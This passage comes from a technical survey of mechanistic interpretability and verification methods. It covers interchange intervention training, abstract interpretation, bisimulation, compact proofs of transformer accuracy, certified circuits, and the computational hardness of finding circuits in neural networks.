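| Transcoders, which replace a component with a sparser one | the function of each component, within ε | patterns that involve several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace an output through learned features | the function of the whole model, within ε | which original component does what |
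| Transformers trained with very few non-zero weights | nothing, since the model is new | how any existing model works |

Methods lower in the table have more freedom to find natural parts, but it becomes harder to connect those parts to the original model.

Researchers using causal abstraction normally start from a proposed algorithm, whereas in refinement they start from the model and look for parts from which they might extract one. Gauderis and colleagues match their refinements to the strict component-level abstractions of Lorenz and Tull, in which τ leaves values unchanged. Such a refinement never merges values, so it could not replace 33 votes with their total.

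Refinement also can't always identify which steps a network takes, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are equally exact and equally long. Even interchange interventions can give such alternatives equal scores. Gauderis and colleagues therefore present refinement as a source of candidates for distributed alignment search, not as a replacement for it.

### Is a shorter description easier to understand?

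Compressing a model could make it harder to explain. Under the parsimony criterion, compression is worthwhile when it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. In the matrix example, explaining a sum, a difference and a rotation must take at most 8 bits more than explaining the undivided matrix. It probably takes less, but nobody has a way to measure a reader's effort in bits.

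Gauderis and colleagues give two reasons to expect compression to help. One is the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system if it has learned a task well enough to hold some implicit explanation of that task. The other is a theorem about compositional sparsity. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be divided into a manageable number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs, which also limits the number of connections between them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the smaller functions.

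They also prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the code used to count bits never gives a shorter description to a model that is harder to interpret. The researchers point out that the values of 8 and 16 bits do not satisfy this condition, and designing a code that does would require already knowing what people find easy to interpret. Meeting the criterion lowers only an upper limit on the length of the explanation, so the explanation itself may not get shorter.

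It is easy to construct cases where a description gets shorter without getting clearer. Suppose every output of another 4 × 4 matrix is a multiple of one weighted sum of the inputs. We can describe this matrix with 4 numbers for the sum and 4 for the multiples. Including two boxes and three wires, the description takes 144 bits, 32 fewer than for the full matrix. If the inputs are a loan applicant's salary, savings, open loans and number of pets, the saving is the same whether the weighted sum is a recognisable measure of creditworthiness or a mixture that nobody has a word for.

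A short rule can also have results that are hard to predict. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until the number reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, and starting from 27 takes 111. Each step is easy to understand, but few people could predict either figure without doing the calculation. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary description length assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which describes people poorly. They suggest epiplexity, a measure designed for observers with limited computing power, as a possible replacement.

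Conversely, a decision tree with 10,000 questions is very long, but a reader can follow the path for any one case. People usually call rule-based models interpretable only if they are small, which supports the link between length and understanding. But Tull and colleagues treat size as separate from interpretability, and say that readers of a huge tree may just need software to trace its decisions.

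As evidence, Gauderis and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression often produced interpretable parts. They report no experiment with human readers. A direct test would give people two equally faithful divisions of the same model, one with a longer description than the other, and ask them to predict what happens when one part changes. Until such tests link shorter descriptions to better understanding, description length is a reasonable way to rank divisions for people to examine, but a short description is not evidence that anyone will understand the result.

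### Training a network to have the right parts

Researchers can also choose the parts before training instead of searching for them in a finished network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable of a causal model to a group of neurons. It then adds a loss to the network's training that compares the network's output with the causal model's after each swap. Distributed alignment search later adopted the same kind of loss, but in interchange intervention training the variables' locations stay fixed while the network changes. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the causal model is an interchange abstraction of the network.

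The smallest example is a network that should return true only if both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden neurons, one for each input, and returns true if their sum exceeds 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right. But if we combine the first neuron's value for (true, false) with the second neuron's value for (false, true), both neurons should stand for "true", yet their sum is only 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 percent. One training update on a failed swap adjusted the weights and the threshold enough to make all 32 succeed.

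In a larger experiment, the input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test data included those combinations.

| Training | Correct answers in the test | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Extra examples made by exchanging parts of images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
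| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Without swaps between positions, the method was no better than ordinary training, as the last row shows. These swaps teach the network that all four positions hold the same kind of thing.

Extra examples worked almost as well here, but a model trained on them can answer correctly without having the intended structure. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related, extra examples led to perfect accuracy on the task but very low interchange intervention accuracy. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracies close to 100 percent when the researchers placed the variable in one of the later layers they tried.

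The method requires a good algorithm in advance, so it suits tasks that people already understand. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) used it to teach spelling to models that read text in chunks of several letters. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applied it to patients with type 1 diabetes, and notes that the results can depend on which neurons are assigned to which variable. In *CAuSE* (2025), the causal model is itself a network, and a second network learns to copy its internal process. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a related technique for models that report on their own internal signals. The technique replaces a signal with a random value during training and rewards the model for reporting the new value, so the report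 has to depend on that signal.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that the original method never intervenes on neurons that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so it can miss their effect on the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One neuron holds 3x, and two spare neurons each hold x. The output adds one spare neuron and subtracts the other, so the two normally cancel out. Every swap of the intended neuron gives the right output, but changing either spare neuron alone changes the output. Their strict version also swaps the spare neurons during training and penalises any effect on the answer. The penalty covers only the kinds of input used in training, so a spare neuron may still affect the answer on other kinds.

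This method produced 86 transformers whose algorithms are known, so researchers can use them to test tools for finding circuits. Tests on these transformers showed that one such tool, ACDC, works better than another, subnetwork probing, which earlier tests had left unclear.

But the strict method doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to extend the benchmark with 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left 8.

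## Proving properties of a system through an abstraction of it

A proof covers every input, unlike tests with interchange interventions, which cover only some. Computer scientists often prove properties of a program by reasoning about a simpler abstraction of it. The abstraction may be imprecise, but it must include everything the program can do.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. In this method, the analyst runs a program once on a description of many inputs, such as "x is between 0 and 1", instead of running it on each input separately. The description is an abstract state, and the values that fit it are concrete states. The abstraction function α turns a set of concrete states into the most precise abstract state that covers it. The concretization function γ turns an abstract state into the set of all concrete states that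 fit it. With intervals as abstract states, α({0.2, 0.7}) = [0.2, 0.7], and γ([0.2, 0.7]) is the set of all numbers from 0.2 to 0.7.

The two functions form a Galois connection if, for every set C of concrete states and every abstract state A,

α(C) ⊑ A exactly when C ⊆ γ(A),

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". A most precise description does not always exist. No polygon is the best one around a disc, for example, because a polygon with more sides can always fit more tightly.

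Each step f of the program also needs an abstract version, f#. It is sound if

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f#(A)), for every abstract state A.

This resembles the consistency condition, with "is contained in" instead of "equals". The abstract step must include every result that occurs, but it may also include results that never occur, so computer scientists call it an over-approximation. Some imprecision is unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do.

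A high-level model that fails as a causal abstraction can still be sound if it is allowed to give vague answers. In the petition where voter 1 counts double, setting the first group's count to 20 has no definite effect if the other groups cast 29 yes votes, so a sound model would return "passes or fails". It could still return "passes" with 30 or more other yes votes and "fails" with 28 or fewer. Similarly, the simplified model of total cholesterol could give the risk of heart disease under do(Total = 1) as between 0.1 and 0.9.

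### A loose bound and how to tighten it

Suppose a network computes relu(x) − relu(x) for x in [0, 1]. Since relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, each term lies in [0, 1]. The difference between two numbers in that interval ranges from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, so interval analysis gives the bound [−1, 1]. The output is always 0. The bound is sound but loose, because the intervals do not record that the two terms are equal.

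The same thing happens in the network that adds three digits. Its hidden neurons lie in [0, 27] and [−9, 18], so interval analysis puts their average in [−4.5, 22.5]. The average equals a + b, which is always between 0 and 18.

Now suppose we need to prove that relu(x) − relu(x) never exceeds 0.5. The bound [−1, 1] does not settle this, but we can refine the abstraction using its own false alarms:

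1. Find a case in which the abstract run breaks the property. Here the left term is 1 and the right term is 0.
2. Check whether a real input produces it. The left term requires x = 1 and the right term requires x = 0, so none does.
3. Make the abstraction precise enough to exclude this case, and repeat. If a real input had produced it, the property would be false and the search would stop.

This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. One way to do the last step is to split the input range. Interval analysis then gives [−0.5, 0.5] on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which proves the property. A bound of 0.01 would require 100 pieces, and splitting ten inputs this finely would require 100^10. The other way is to record that the two terms are equal, which gives 0 without any splitting, so knowing why a system works can remove the need to check a very large number of cases.

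### Simulation and bisimulation

An abstraction of a system that moves from state to state must account for every move. For example, a lift that serves four floors and moves one floor at a time can be described with three abstract states, "bottom" for floor 1, "middle" for floors 2 and 3, and "top" for floor 4. The abstract lift can make a move whenever some real move corresponds to it, so from "middle" it can go to "bottom", "middle" or "top".

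A relation between real and abstract states is a simulation if, whenever it relates s to t and the system can move from s to s′, the abstraction can move from t to some t′ related to s′. The abstract lift simulates the real one, so the real lift can never do anything that the abstract lift can't. For example, the abstract lift can't go from bottom to top in one move, so neither can the real one. But the abstract lift can get there in two moves, while the real lift needs three.

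A bisimulation also requires every abstract move from t to match some real move from s. The abstraction above fails this requirement because the lift cannot go straight from floor 2 to the top. If we also merge floors 1 and 4 into "end", the abstraction becomes a bisimulation, because from either end the lift can only go to the middle, and from either middle floor it can go to an end or to the other middle floor. However, the abstraction no longer records which end the lift is at.

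For random processes, the probabilities of the moves must match too. If the original three-state matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, merging the values 1 and 2 is a bisimulation, because each leads to the merged value with probability 0.8.

### Maps between coalgebras

All these systems are coalgebras. A coalgebra is a set of states X with a function t from X to F(X), where F specifies what one step produces.

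| System | What one step produces |
|---|---|
| Deterministic machine | one next state |
| Lift | a set of possible next states |
| Random process | a probability distribution over next states |
| Environment of an agent | an observation, and a distribution over next states for each action |

F has to be a functor, so that a translation f of states also gives a translation F(f) of what a step produces. The translation f from X to Y is a coalgebra homomorphism if

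t_Y ∘ f = F(f) ∘ t_X.

This is the consistency condition for a single step. For the lift, F(f) translates each floor in the set of possible next floors. The map to "end" and "middle" is a homomorphism, but the map to "bottom", "middle" and "top" is not. From floor 2, taking the step first gives {bottom, middle}, while translating first gives {bottom, middle, top}. The second set contains the first, so this map is still a simulation.

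A forum post, *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, proposes structure-preserving maps as a general account of good abstraction. Its examples include image classification, where the abstraction of an image must preserve everything needed to predict the label, and agents that act in a random environment. The post's only argument for this formalism is that many examples fit it, and the post concedes that the definition ignores an agent's goals.

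Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, apply coalgebra maps to agents that learn from rewards. Such agents often face too many states to plan over, so researchers use an encoder φ that maps each state s to a simpler state z. The encoder is a homomorphism if s and φ(s) always give the same observation and, for every action a,

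P(z′ | φ(s), a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ that φ maps to z′.

A warehouse robot could ignore the colour of the shelves, for instance, if colour affected neither its observations nor its movements.

The paper also proves which properties transfer. An invariant is a property that guarantees a safe observation now and is certain to still hold after the next step, so a system that starts with it stays safe. Given an invariant of the detailed system, the abstract states that stand for at least one detailed state that satisfies it form an invariant of the abstract system. Verification usually needs the opposite direction. An invariant of the abstract system also keeps the detailed one safe, because the observations match and every possible detailed step has an abstract counterpart.

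Matching long-term rewards is a weaker requirement than homomorphism. If rewards lose half their value with each step, a reward of 1 now is worth the same as a reward of 2 after one step. Merging a state that leads to the first reward with a state that leads to the second preserves their value but makes it impossible to predict the next reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that homomorphism is a strong requirement that many abstractions do not meet.

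### What transfers from the abstraction to the system

Safety properties proved for an over-approximation also hold for the system, because if no abstract run reaches a bad state, no real run does. An abstract run does not prove that the system can behave that way, since it may not correspond to any real run. For the adding network, interval analysis proves that the output is between 0 and 27 for all 1,000 combinations of digits, without reference to a + b as an intermediate step.

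An exact causal abstraction correctly predicts the effects of the interventions on its list. For example, setting S to 9 on the inputs (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 12. Interval analysis can overlap with causal abstraction because it can treat an intervention as another input. If S is set to any value in [9, 10] while c stays 3, the output must lie in [12, 13].

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow α and γ from abstract interpretation to test explanations of networks. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps and require, with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs, that

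- α translates the network's internal state after each step into the algorithm's state;
- the output stays the same when the algorithm's steps replace the network's and γ translates the result back into activations.

Both must hold for single steps and for all steps up to a given point, because small errors can accumulate. Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs without directly checking that internal states match. But their replacements also use values from the same input. In the adding network, γ turns S = 3 and c = 3 back into the neuron values (6, 0), so they never test what happens when S is 9. They also estimate ε from test data, so their result is statistical rather than a proof.

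### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

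Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a theorem that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst case. The record of the program's run forms most of the proof, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

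They wrote 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for four of them.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's three paths, and check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

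The second strategy relies on a theorem that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences built from an input's numbers, it is also right on the input itself. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points.

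The correction in the third row addresses the problem with relu(x) − relu(x). When two terms depend on the same variable, bounding them separately allows the variable to take a different value in each. The correction moves the average of one term into the other before bounding them, which reduces the loss.

At a given length, more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The explanation treats attention as depending on a single pattern, the size of each number. This pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and the guarantees were tighter for networks in which it dominated more. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio between the two patterns' strengths accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness.

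The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of at most 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but anyone proving a worst-case bound has to allow for a total of 1 unless they can rule it out. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggest that guarantees for typical cases might have to replace worst-case proofs.

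### Later work on compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had attributed different algorithms to these networks, and the new explanation unifies their accounts. The proof builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far it scores the right answer above the others, and bounds how much the real network can differ from it.

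For rearrangements of five objects, the check ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The checking program must return a valid bound even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, the bare claim that the network is accurate could serve as an explanation. A successful proof thus establishes the network's accuracy, but it supports the explanation only indirectly, by showing that the explanation reduced the computation without weakening the bound much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

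Each of these proofs required people to write a new argument for the task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. If ε_l is the bound on the error after layer l, then

ε_l = K_l ε_(l−1) + new error at layer l,

where K_l limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double the error and added 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be about 41. The actual bounds were useful for individual blocks of neurons but not for a full model.

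Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this overlap. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature's average share of the total contribution to a neuron rose from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

### Proofs about small regions of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in image classifiers. They used a verification program to prove that, for every input in a region around each chosen image, a proposed circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a set amount. They compared this with the usual method, which checks only sampled inputs.

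| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held throughout the region by construction. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, but sampling took less than a second. The networks were small because verification programs cannot yet handle the largest models.

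In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated words. They used 60 sentences with a repeated name and allowed every number in the embedded input to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that the most-attended word stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. These changes are far too small to turn one word into another, so the result does not cover rewording. For deeper layers, the method estimates the error from samples and adds a safety margin, which is weaker than a complete proof.

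In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) showed that replacing one word with a synonym could change most of the strongest features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2. They then proved bounds on the difference between the model's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction over regions of nearby activations. Training the autoencoder using such regions lowered the bound at layer 6 by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21 percent of the smallest rewordings, so some of the instability probably comes from the model itself. Each proof covers one layer, and its region is built from sampled activations instead of by tracing all the rewordings through the earlier layers.

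### How hard it is to find and check an explanation

Faster programs can extend these methods, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that some of the underlying problems are hard in general. One is deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that by itself gives the network's output on a particular input. This problem is NP-complete, so we can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Trying every subset of 100 neurons would take 2^100 tests.

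Requiring the circuit to be right on all inputs makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder. With this requirement, there is no fast general method even for checking a proposed circuit, unless a widely held conjecture is false. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

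A more modest, achievable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. To find one for a single input, we fix an order in which to remove neurons. The full network gives the right output and, we assume, the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron must make the output wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

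The result may still contain many useless neurons. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which even a stronger condition does not guarantee the smallest circuit. A network combines the outputs of its components with XOR, and a circuit in it consists of three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit returns x₂. Removing any one component gives a wrong result, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

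A property can also be easier to check when it involves few neurons. It is hard to decide whether an output survives the removal of any k neurons from a large group, but a group of 20 has only about a million subsets to try.

Adolfi and colleagues' results concern multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of successive layers of neurons, and treat individual neurons as the units of explanation. They also apply to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain such networks. Like most hardness results, they depend on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP and describe the worst case over all possible networks. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also don't rule out sound methods that sometimes reach no conclusion, such as interval analysis.
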